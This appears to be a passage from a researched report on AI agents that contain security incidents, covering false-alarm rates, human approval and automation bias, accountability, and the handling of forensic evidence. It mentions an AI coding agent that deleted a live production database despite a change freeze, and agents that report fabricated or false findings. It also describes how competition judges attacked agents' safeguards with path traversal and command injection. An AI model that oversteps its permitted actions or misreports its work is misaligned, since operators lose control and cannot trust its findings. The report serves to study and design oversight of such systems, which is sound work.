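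*ADR* (2026) describes a system that watches for security problems in companies' use of AI agents. In live operation, analysts judged 34 per cent of the sessions it sent them to be real problems. Another 17 per cent involved behaviour that was suspicious but not malicious, mostly by the companies' own security testers, and 49 per cent were false alarms. The low share of real problems is acceptable because the system deliberately sends complicated cases to a person, and a wasted review takes only a few minutes. With so many false alarms, the same alerts would be a poor basis for cutting people off automatically.

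Red Canary claims a true positive rate of 99.6 per cent, validated by customers, but this figure too measures detection, not containment. A correct alert can still lead to a bad action, for instance if the AI responder isolates the wrong server.

*Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) describes TITAN, a system that identifies risky accounts, addresses and other entities for Microsoft's security platform. Microsoft reports that, with TITAN, the platform disrupted 21 per cent more incidents and did so 1.9 times faster, with 99 per cent precision. It based the precision figure on customer feedback and its researchers' examination of thousands of incidents. No comparable independent figure for live containment seems to exist.

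The table below gives the largest *W* at which acting at once would pay, again with *D* set at $10,000. The figures for the two systems that only raise alerts are calculated as if an AI responder had acted on every alert.

| Measurement | What people checked | Share correct | Largest *W* |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ADR | Sessions sent for review | 34% | $5,200 |
| Microsoft Security Copilot | Alerts | 80.1% | $40,000 |
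| Canale's simulation, 0.8 threshold | Containment actions | 87.5% | $70,000 |
| Microsoft's platform with TITAN | Containment actions | 99% | $990,000 |

These figures are compatible because the systems select their cases differently. A product that acts only on the clearest attacks can be right 99 per cent of the time, while one that asks people about anything odd will often be wrong. The table doesn't show how many attacks each system missed, and a very selective product may leave most attacks to people.

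Other vendors publish the speed of containment without the error rate. According to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026), Blackpoint's system contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in under two minutes on average, and in as little as 21 seconds. The company says it validates the system so that it acts only on high-confidence threats. Without a rate of wrongful containment, a customer can't tell whether the speed justifies the risk of mistakes.

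In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. They conclude that the field has built agents that can act but has not yet learned to limit their authority or audit their behaviour. They also point out that an agent's success at a task doesn't show whether it stayed within its permitted scope. *OpenSec* notes that a model that correctly classifies 94 per cent of alerts might still try to contain almost all of them, including the harmless ones. In its simulated incidents, GPT-5.2 acted at the fourth step, before the attacker had moved to another system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70 per cent of the episode before acting.

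### Who gets wrongly contained

The sources are more consistent about the causes of false alarms than about their frequency. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that scores how far to trust each user of Amazon's cloud. The system wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of legitimate activity. About 38 per cent of these errors came from staff travelling abroad, 31 per cent from automated software deployments, and 21 per cent from administrators doing maintenance after hours. Microsoft's reviewers also found that harmless administrative work can look like an attack in progress, and Canale gives the example of an engineer whom the system isolated during an outage.

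Administrators and deployment systems are expensive to cut off, and alerts about them may also be the least likely to be true, so an average *p* can mislead. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time overall might be right only 80 per cent of the time about administrators. With *D* at $10,000, acting at once on an administrator's account would then be worthwhile only if *W* were less than $40,000.

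Somebody in the company usually knows about the travel or maintenance in advance. The Amazon cloud framework lets staff report travel, applies different standards to automated accounts, and gives administrators extra trust during declared maintenance. These changes reduced the false positive rate from 6.7 to 4.1 per cent. The reduction is useful but incomplete, since the three causes had produced about 6 of the original 6.7 percentage points. An intruder who learns the maintenance schedule may also get the extra trust.

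*SecODD* (2026) describes a hypothetical case of this kind. An AI agent sees a server rename large numbers of files, which is typical of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends all sessions and freezes the server's service account. But the renaming is part of an approved data migration, and customers lose a service. The paper proposes reducing the agent's authority whenever it lacks information about planned changes, requiring two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything, and suspending its authority after repeated false alarms about the same kind of critical machine. All three seem sensible, although waiting for a second sign would delay containment.

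### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A defensive change can do far more harm when it reaches many machines at once. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its security software that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. No AI responder made this mistake, so *SecODD* cites the outage as an example of a security tool disrupting services, not of wrongful containment. But an AI responder that sends a new blocking rule to every machine would carry a similar risk.

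If each crashed machine cost its owner only $100, an invented and probably low figure, the total would be $850 million. With *D* at $10,000, a change with that *W* would be worth making only if there were more than 85,000 real attacks for every false alarm. An attack on a whole fleet would threaten more than $10,000, but even with *D* at $100 million, the threshold would be about 89 per cent. The outage also shows the limits of quick reversal. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not restart the machines that had already crashed, and people had to repair many of them by hand.

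Hurried patching may have caused similar trouble in November 2026. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes some of that month's outages, including problems at banks, to a rapid series of security patches for flaws that AI had discovered. The commentary comes from a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, and it acknowledges that the causes still need to be clarified. It also says that in October many website owners deliberately took their sites offline to fix a flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language. They accepted a definite loss of service to avoid a possible attack, which can be reasonable when *D* is large enough.

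An organisation can reduce *W* by making a change on a few machines first. Suppose an AI responder sends a new rule to 50 computers, waits ten minutes and continues only if they still work. At $500 of damage a minute, the pause costs $5,000 if the attack is real. If the rule crashes computers, it crashes 50 instead of the whole fleet. A ten-minute pause won't reveal a fault that appears only after a day, and it may be too long against an intruder who needs only minutes. The organisation therefore has to choose the length of the pause for each kind of change.

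## Whether human approval catches errors and makes someone answerable

Waiting for a person's approval can catch the AI responder's mistakes, but its value depends on how many of them that person would notice. People also want approval so that somebody is answerable if the responder takes a hospital's booking system offline. Approval can serve one of these purposes without the other. For example, an engineer who signs without reading catches no mistakes, but the company can still blame her because her name is in the log.

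### Automation bias and lost awareness

*Automation bias* is the tendency to check less when an automated recommendation is available, and to follow it even when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves. It also cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Anchoring is a related tendency. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own, and an approval screen usually shows the decision first.

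People can also lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what state a system is in and what the automation is doing to it. An analyst who has spent three hours approving isolations may not know which servers are still connected. If the AI responder then crashes, or turns out to have been wrong for hours, she has to find out which servers are connected before she can do anything useful.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from complacency about automation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey that found this complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that it is hard to train away. The experts became less vigilant because the automation was consistently right, and recovered when its reliability varied. After an AI responder has been right many times in a row, its reviewer may therefore be badly prepared to catch an error.

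### From analysing to choosing an action

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey studied how people are affected as automation does more of the work. It combined 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of one of the four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues, or extended to a later one.

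Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and around 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
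| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance while it worked but left people worse at taking over when it failed. The researchers separately examined six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In these experiments, more automation correlated with better normal performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). Their explanation is that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, so people who no longer choose are less able to take over.

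This finding favours automating only analysis, but many approval gates also automate the choice of action. An AI responder that recommends revoking a key and waits for a click has already selected the action. To stay on the safer side of the boundary, it would have to report that the intruder has read the key, list the services that accept it, and leave the engineer to decide what to do. That takes longer, and judging by the +0.68, the organisation would probably also lose some performance when the responder is right.

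The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from a team that included Onnasch and Manzey. Most of the 18 experiments used students. The experiments also measured how well people did the work by hand after the automation had stopped completely, whereas an approver more often faces a system that still works but gives a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. Jamieson and Skraaning accept the meta-analysis's selection of studies but doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

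None of the experiments in the meta-analysis involved a language model, which would make the boundary between analysis and recommendation harder to draw. If a model's analysis describes a login as "consistent with credential theft", it has partly recommended disabling the account. A model can also produce a fluent argument for a wrong conclusion, which people may find harder to resist than a wrong warning light, though the experiments didn't test this.

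### How security analysts use language models

Field evidence shows how security analysts use language models, but not yet how many errors the analysts catch. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 per cent asked the model to explain, analyse or write commands, 22 per cent involved writing or editing text, and 11 per cent involved code and scripts. Only about 4 per cent asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. The paper concludes that the analysts used the model to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves.

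The 4 per cent figure is encouraging for anyone who wants AI to do the analysis and people to make the decisions, but it counts only what analysts asked for. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4's answers often also pointed out suspicious behaviour, described risks and suggested next steps, so the analyst could receive something close to a verdict without asking for one. The study didn't measure accuracy or speed, so it can't show whether the analysts noticed when GPT-4 was wrong.

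The setting also made it easier for analysts to stay independent. They had volunteered for the trial, and because the model had no access to eSentire's systems, they had to paste material into a separate browser page. They also had to decide what to ask, so they did some of the thinking themselves. The model could not disable an account or queue a request for someone to approve.

More recent interviews suggest that analysts worry about their own reliance on AI. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who worked in or managed security operations centres at 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports but rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. As they delegated more, their concern shifted from false alarms to missing attacks by trusting the model too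 much. The researchers had listed over-reliance among five risks for discussion, which may have made it more prominent. Participants were still willing to adopt the models and said competitive pressure left them few alternatives.

A person can also contribute knowledge that no log contains. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) draws on earlier field studies showing that security work depends on context and unwritten knowledge. Its researchers worked as analysts in a security operations centre while testing an AI assistant. Such knowledge could have prevented the wrongful isolation in *SecODD*'s data-migration example, but only if the approval request had reached someone who knew about the migration.

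### What happens when people approve many actions

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, and a company could be wrong to read it as growing trust in the system. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) raises the same plausible concern, using illustrative figures of five requests a day for one reviewer and 500 for another. By the 300th harmless request, the second reviewer is ready to approve a malicious one.

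*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For instance, approving a command that runs a script allows everything in the script to run. These reports can't show how often review works, because people seldom report errors that somebody caught.

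In the closest experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the 18 actions the assistant attempted were necessary for the participant's stated goals. The other seven, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond those goals.

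One group approved or refused every action. Another group decided on only ten, including all seven that went too far, because a model had already allowed the other eight, which were harmless. The last group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Design | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked overall |
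|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model screens actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Participants who reviewed every action still approved two in five of the excessive ones, meaning those nobody had asked for. They spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions. Participants in the screened group approved nearly half of the excessive actions, even though these made up seven of their ten prompts. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so asking reviewers whether they feel in control is a poor way to find out whether they are.

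The experiment gives mixed evidence on setting authority in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the actions came up. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. After correction for multiple comparisons, this group's lower blocking rate was statistically reliable only against the group that approved everything. A security team that writes "a person decides" beside every difficult action may likewise postpone its decisions and then approve excessive actions.

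Yan's percentages shouldn't be applied directly to security staff, because the participants were laypeople in a session of about 11 minutes, and some may have liked the extra help. For example, 88 per cent of those who approved every action let the assistant ring the airport. The experiment didn't vary the number of requests while keeping everything else the same, so it can't show how much worse people become as requests increase. No 2026 experiment seems to have done this with incident responders.

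A reviewer who misses many errors can still be worth waiting for. Suppose the reviewer in the payment-system example wrongly approves action on 40 per cent of false alarms but never dismisses a real attack. Waiting then avoids an average of $300,000 per false alarm instead of $500,000, and the threshold for acting at once falls only from 98 to about 97 per cent. For the laptop, it falls from 9 to about 6 per cent. Weak review changes the threshold most when the harm from delay and the harm from acting on a false alarm are closer in size.

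### Who can be held responsible

The basic argument for keeping a person behind serious decisions is that nobody can fine, dismiss or sue a language model, while a company and its employees can face these consequences or similar ones. Ghanem adds that accountability also works in advance, since people take more care over a decision they expect to justify.

The argument shows that someone must answer for an AI responder, but this needn't be the person who approves each action. If a bank's responder disconnects its payment system, the bank has to deal with its customers and regulator whether or not an analyst approved it. Ghanem describes a case from 2025 in which an AI coding agent deleted a live production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The supplier's chief executive answered for it publicly and said that it "should never be possible". The company then separated development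 data from production data and improved its data recovery, which probably did more good than blaming an individual would have.

An approval record identifies an individual inside the organisation, which can be unfair to that person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. A night-shift analyst is in this position if she has 20 seconds to decide, a one-paragraph summary and a manager who expects quick containment. The record will show that she approved the action, even though others chose the model, wrote the summary format and decided how many people would be on duty.

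*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets a stricter test, requiring that an outsider be able to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. The analyst fails this test, but the manager who chose the AI responder's powers might pass if he or she understood what those powers allowed. Supporters of setting authority in advance want responsibility to begin when people design the system for much the same reason.

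### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene or stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. A person can be able to stop a system without approving each of its actions, so the duty is compatible with a responder that acts without prior approval while somebody watches.

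These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Many AI responders will probably fall outside them even then. The Act counts safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but a recital in the text adopted in 2024 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but don't bind as its articles do. A responder that also operated a substation's physical switches would have a much weaker claim to the exception.

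Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to human intervention in certain decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Dismissing an employee because an AI responder had labelled her an insider threat would very likely be serious enough, but locking her account for an hour probably would not.

### What other checks can replace

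Ghanem asks which benefits of human review an organisation could get in some other way. He starts from independence, because a check is useful only if it doesn't fail in the same places as the thing it checks. He writes about models that build, defend and test software, but his arithmetic also applies to an AI responder and its reviewer:

errors that escape = (responder's error rate × reviewer's miss rate) + covariance.

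The covariance is positive when the responder and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the responder is wrong in 10 per cent of its proposals, and the reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors that somebody else has planted. If their failures were independent, 2 per cent of all proposals would be wrong and get through. But if the reviewer misses half of the responder's own errors, perhaps because the responder's explanation makes them look reasonable, 5 per cent get through. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected under independence. Here it is 2.5, and a ratio of 1 would mean the failures were independent.

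A human reviewer is not automatically independent by this measure. Ghanem predicts that reviewers who see the machine's verdict first will share more of its errors than those who record their own judgement first. He treats this as an untested hypothesis.

Other checks can provide some independence. A second model from another developer may catch errors that the first one misses, although the two probably learned from much of the same text. Ghanem cites two preprints on programs written by AI. In one, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining five models gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the models were independent. Ordinary software can do better on narrow questions. A program that compares a server's name with tonight's maintenance list isn't prone to the same errors as a language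 model, but it can only check what someone put on the list.

Ghanem concludes that people keep three functions. They specify what the system should do and which harms it should accept. No automatic check can determine whether a company should keep paying its staff while an intruder may be reading the payroll. People also remain accountable, and under current rules that accountability can't pass to a machine. Finally, they keep a last-resort power to halt the system from outside, because an intruder who has deceived or corrupted the model may have defeated every check that depends on it. Separate software may trigger the halt, but a person must decide when it should.

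None of these functions requires a person to approve individual actions. Ghanem would let software isolate a production machine within preset limits if the organisation had tested automatic restoration. Otherwise, he would require approval. He expects that, at high volume, checking a sample of reversible actions afterwards would catch more errors than approving every action. His paper reports no new experiment, and this prediction is also untested.

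The division is sensible for routine containment but less complete during an unusual incident, such as the one involving the intruder's logs on a stranger's computer, when people may have to work out the specification as they go. The halt is also limited by how long it takes to reach someone who can order it. If an AI responder wrongly isolates a machine every two seconds and reaching that person takes ten minutes, 300 machines will be offline by then.

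### When approval is more than a formality

The reviewer needs enough time to check the evidence. If an attack moves too fast for that, Ghanem would either authorise the action in advance, within limits, or not let the machine take it. A reviewer who typically approves a server's isolation in three seconds has not opened the logs, and the organisation can catch this by comparing how long reviews take with how long they should take.

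The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come only from the model. Valhuntir's link from each finding back to the tool's output is a good start. For an action on a live network, the screen should also show what depends on the machine and what the responder has already done, so that someone approving an eleventh isolation knows about the first ten. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes a similar recommendation to guard against small actions that add up. For the most disruptive actions, the reviewer could record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. This takes longer, so it suits the payment system better than the laptop.

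Refusal has to be a real option for reviewers. If a security centre rewards staff for containing attacks quickly and questions them whenever they refuse an action, they will learn to approve. Ghanem wants reviewers to be independent of the team that builds or operates the model, but a firm with three security staff can hardly arrange that. It could at least decide in advance what happens after a refusal, such as closer monitoring of the machine, so that refusing doesn't mean doing nothing.

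Finally, the organisation has to measure how often reviewers refuse proposals. Suppose earlier checks show that 4 per cent of an AI responder's proposals are wrong. Among 200 proposals there should be about eight errors, so a reviewer who has approved all 200 is probably not checking them. Refusing eight proposals is only weak evidence of careful review, because eight refusals chosen at random would catch, on average, about a third of one error.

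A better test is to plant errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers harmless but materially wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers detect. The test needs a reasonable number of cases, because a reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors (80 per cent) could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere between about 56 and 94 per cent. If the rate is very low, the approval gate adds little except delay, and the organisation should give the AI responder only the powers it would trust the responder to use alone.

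## Who controls the evidence

Authority over evidence needs its own rules, because one command can both stop an attack and destroy the evidence of it. Even if nobody goes to court, an organisation uses that evidence to work out what the intruder took, which customers to tell and which keys to revoke, and an insurer or regulator may ask for it months later.

The evidence from an incident also includes records of what the AI responder did. If the responder isolates the wrong server, the logs that would show the mistake are among the evidence it handles. An organisation that lets the responder edit or delete those logs may be unable to investigate either the intruder or the responder.

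### What disappears with a wiped server

Suppose an intruder runs a program in the memory of a customer database server. The program collects records, encrypts them with a key that exists only in memory, and sends them out. At 02:10 the AI responder notices 4 gigabytes leaving the server and reimages it. By 02:40 a clean server is running and the attack is over. But the network logs contain only encrypted traffic, and reimaging the server erased the key. The company knows how much data left but not whose, so it may have to warn all 200,000 customers about a theft that affected 3,000.

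Vobbili's agent dealt with partly similar malware in a practice case from the SANS Institute. The malware was "fileless", meaning it ran in memory without an ordinary program file on the disk. The list of network connections showed only an internal proxy, a machine that passes traffic on to the internet, so the agent first concluded that the malware had no outside controller. It then found the controller's address in the text of a command. Someone who had kept only the list of connections could not have corrected the mistake.

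Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, tell investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. The guide, better known as RFC 3227, is a best-practice document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The table follows their *order of volatility* for a typical system. The last column adds what usually happens when someone wipes and reinstalls the machine.

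| Order | Evidence | What it can show | After reimaging |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Processor registers and cache | What the processor is doing at that instant | Lost |
| 2 | Memory, running programs, network tables | Hidden programs, open connections, encryption keys | Lost |
| 3 | Temporary file systems | The intruder's working files | Lost |
| 4 | Disk | Installed programs, deleted files | Mostly lost |
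| 5 | Logs on other machines | Logins, network traffic | Kept |
| 6 | Physical set-up and network layout | Which machines could reach each other | Kept |
| 7 | Archives, such as backup tapes | Earlier states of the system | Kept |

Switching the machine off loses the evidence in the first two rows, so Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting it down before evidence collection is complete. They also noted in 2002 that reinstalling a system had become much easier while archiving evidence had not, which made reinstalling tempting. Server templates have since made it more so.

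Disconnecting a machine is usually safer for evidence than wiping it, but some malware has a "deadman switch" that erases evidence when the machine loses its network connection. Copying the memory first reduces this risk. At one gigabyte a second, 64 gigabytes of memory takes about a minute to copy. A 4-terabyte disk at 200 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours, which is too long to leave an intruder connected. A company with good server templates can avoid most of that delay by starting a new server and keeping the old one, disconnected, for the investigators. This requires some extra hardware or storage, but it removes much of the conflict between containing an intrusion and preserving evidence.

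### Handling rules written for people

Brezinski and Killalea want investigators to collect first and analyse later. They advise making an exact copy of the disk and then a second copy for analysis, because even opening a file can change its recorded access time. Investigators should run their own tools from read-only media, since an intruder may have replaced the programs on the machine, but a rootkit can still hide things from those tools.

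The chain of custody has to record who found and collected each item, where and when they did so, who examined it, who held it, how they stored it, and how it changed hands. When an AI responder collects an item, a useful entry would give the model and harness versions, the account they used, and the person responsible for running them, rather than just "AI agent" and a time.

The ISO/IEC 27037 standard covers how to identify, collect, acquire and preserve digital evidence. The evidence should be relevant, reliable and sufficient, and the handler should be able to justify how it was handled and let an outsider audit the work. Others should be able to repeat the work under the same conditions and reproduce it with different instruments. This is difficult with a language model, which may choose different tools when asked the same question again. The output of an ordinary forensic program is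 much easier to repeat, so the log has to preserve the exact tool calls and not just the model's account of them.

*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Grance, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises readers to consult management and lawyers before applying its practices. An AI responder that collects evidence within seconds leaves no time for this during an attack, so the consultation has to happen beforehand. Brezinski and Killalea also advise that collection procedures leave as few decisions as possible for the crisis, and they recommend automation for speed and accuracy. Guidance from well before language models therefore supports automatic collection, provided that people have settled the procedure in advance.

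Two newer frameworks from the SANS Institute deal with AI directly. Heather Barnhart, who leads the institute's forensics curriculum, developed both. One follows the best practices of SWGDE, a working group on digital evidence, and covers the whole forensic process. The other applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to incident response. Both emphasise validation and human responsibility but leave each organisation to decide which steps its AI responder may take alone.

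### Keeping the agent from altering what it reads

Software enforces limits on altering evidence more reliably than instructions do. With a *read-only mount*, the operating system attaches a copied disk but blocks any attempt to write to it. This protects the copy but not a running machine, where even the program that copies the memory uses some of it. An agent with administrator rights might also be able to reattach the disk with writing allowed, so it shouldn't have those rights.

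*Typed tools* limit what the agent can request because, unlike a shell (the ordinary command line), they accept only certain kinds of input, such as the name of a registered memory image and a process number. Vobbili added a set of these tools to Protocol SIFT. The set does not include a shell, and its tool for blocking addresses can only propose a block. These limits apply only to the added tools, so an agent that still has a command line could get around them, as in OpenCode's planning mode.

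A typed tool can also have flaws. In *path traversal*, a request gives a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. In *command injection*, an input that looks ordinary, such as a file name, contains a command that the tool passes unchecked to the operating system. The tool therefore has to check the content of each input as well as its type.

The harness can also reject any finding that does not *resolve to an artefact*, meaning a real file, log entry or position in the evidence. Vobbili describes models that add a digit to a network address, turn a Russian domain into a ".com", or call PowerShell "the malware". A check for the exact text would catch the wrong address and domain unless they happened to appear elsewhere in the evidence. It would miss the PowerShell mistake, because PowerShell, a standard Windows program that intruders often misuse, really is on the machine.

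### A hash chain with three records

Investigators also need to know whether anyone has changed the log of the agent's work. In a *hash chain*, each record's hash covers both the record and the previous hash:

*h*<sub>n</sub> = H(*h*<sub>n−1</sub>, *r*<sub>n</sub>).

Here *r*<sub>n</sub> is the record, *h*<sub>n</sub> is its hash, and H is the hash function, commonly SHA-256. A much simpler function, invented for illustration, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts at 0.

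| Record | Calculation | Original hash | Hash if 12 becomes 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Copied 64 GB of memory | 7 × 0 + 64 = 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Found 12 stolen files | 7 × 64 + 12 = 460 | 60 | 50 |
| Isolated 1 server | 7 × 60 + 1 = 421 | 21 | 51 |

If someone changes the number of stolen files in a record from 12 to 2 but leaves the hashes alone, the record no longer matches its hash of 60. A more careful forger would also recalculate the later hashes. The altered chain of 64, 50 and 51 is consistent, so only a saved copy of the original final hash, 21, reveals the change. The saved copy would also reveal that the record had been deleted, because the final hash would become 49.

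The saved hash must be where the agent can't change it, for example on a server that another team controls. It also has to be recent. If the agent's machine sends its latest hash to that server once an hour, an intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite up to an hour of records without being detected. Sending the hash after every record adds little network traffic, since a SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes long.

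The invented function is far too weak for real use. For example, changing 12 to 112 leaves every hash the same. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash.

Even a perfect chain doesn't prove that a finding is true or that the log is complete. If the intruder took 40 files and the agent recorded 12, the hash of that record is still valid. The three hashes would also be the same if the agent had deleted a folder before it isolated the server and nothing had recorded the deletion.

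The harness can reduce the risk of omissions by recording every tool call before it runs, instead of relying on the model to report it. This still misses actions taken outside the harness, which investigators can look for by comparing the chain with logs from other machines.

Some designs add a secret key, so that only a program with the key can produce a valid hash. According to the SANS Institute, one competition judge said that an agent without the key "physically cannot forge a verdict". The agent can't produce the hash itself, but if the program that holds the key approves whatever the agent sends, a false verdict will still get a valid hash.

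### The Find Evil! evaluation

The SANS Institute's Find Evil! competition tested safeguards of this kind between April and August 2026, and every entry had to build on Protocol SIFT. SANS reports that 4,413 people registered, 291 teams submitted working code, and 123 submissions qualified as finalists. Ninety practising incident responders made 1,775 evaluations, about 14 per finalist, before SANS announced five winners on 27 August.

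The judges ran the agents on case data and then attacked their safeguards. They tried to make the agents alter the systems under investigation, and used path traversal and command injection. Before SANS named the winners, judges reran finalists' agents on evidence the teams had never seen and traced the findings back to the raw evidence. This is a much better test than a demonstration by a system's maker. Almost all of the 123 finalists blocked attempts to alter the systems, which SANS attributes to protections in code rather than instructions to the model.

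Protocol SIFT++, which came fifth, refused 14 of 14 destructive attempts, and the hash of the evidence did not change. That is a good result, but the test was small. A system that allowed one attempt in ten, on average, would still refuse 14 in a row about 23 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent. Real attackers don't choose their attempts at random, and will repeat whatever works. The result is more convincing if the agent has no tool that can write to the evidence, because the number of attempts then matters less than whether the agent can change the evidence some other way.

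Luke Pearson, a judge, ran the winning agent, Mulder, on a test disk image. It found 119 of 143 artefacts of compromise, or 83 per cent. SANS's account doesn't say how many harmless items Mulder also reported, so the share of its findings that were wrong is unknown. The 24 missed artefacts also matter for custody, because another examiner can still find them if the organisation keeps the whole disk image, but not if it keeps only what the agent marked as relevant.

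Two other finalists scored higher than Mulder, but on different tests, so the scores don't show that either agent is more thorough. FindEvil, a Linux agent that shares the competition's name, detected 98.6 per cent of 552 attacks in a test suite. Protocol SIFT++ made no errors on a practice case with a public answer key. Anyone can check that result, but the model may have learned about the case during training.

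Mulder made 773 logged tool calls in one investigation of 11 systems. A person can use the log to retrace the work, but at one minute per call that would take almost 13 hours. An examiner will probably check only the calls behind the important findings.

SANS says that, "with fabrication effectively ruled out", judges could compare how thoroughly the agents investigated. This is plausible if fabrication means citing an artefact that doesn't exist, since a good harness can reject those findings automatically, but too strong if it includes false claims about real artefacts. Protocol SIFT++ had marked a rootkit as confirmed before its "Skeptic" component reran the tools and withdrew the claim. Another finalist withdrew four of its own false positives. These corrections are encouraging, but they show that false findings can pass the earlier checks. SANS has not published a rate of false findings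 across the finalists.

SANS also has reasons to want the competition to look successful. It ran the contest, supplied the system that every team had to extend, and distributes winning tools with its own SIFT Workstation. Barnhart, who wrote SANS's AI frameworks, was a judge. But the winning code is open source, so outsiders can repeat the tests. The evidence would be much stronger if an independent group ran the same finalists on new cases and published both the missed and the false findings.

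### "Court-admissible evidence"

The SANS Institute says in its own description of Protocol SIFT that nobody has validated the system for forensic soundness or for use in criminal or civil proceedings, and that it is not admissible in court. The subtitle of Lee's introduction to the system contains a promise of "court-admissible evidence", but Lee is more careful in the article itself. He writes that the system isn't finished and that its safeguards reduce hallucination but don't eliminate it.

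Both statements about admissibility are a little too general, because courts usually decide whether to admit a particular item for a particular use, rather than approve or reject a piece of software for every purpose. For example, a judge might admit a log entry that an agent found, through the testimony of an expert who has checked it, but exclude the agent's conclusion about who wrote the entry.

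In US federal courts, authenticity and reliability are separate requirements. An item is authentic if it is what the party says it is, and the threshold for showing this is fairly low. A hash from the time of collection helps because it shows that nobody has altered the file since, but an unaltered log can still record an agent's wrong conclusion. Reliability concerns whether the conclusion deserves belief. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, points out that a certificate of authenticity doesn't establish reliability.

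Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but its application is less clear when no expert testifies, such as when a technician types in a question and prints the answer without knowing how the system works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of this gap, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. According to Bellin, no rule of evidence squarely prevents this.

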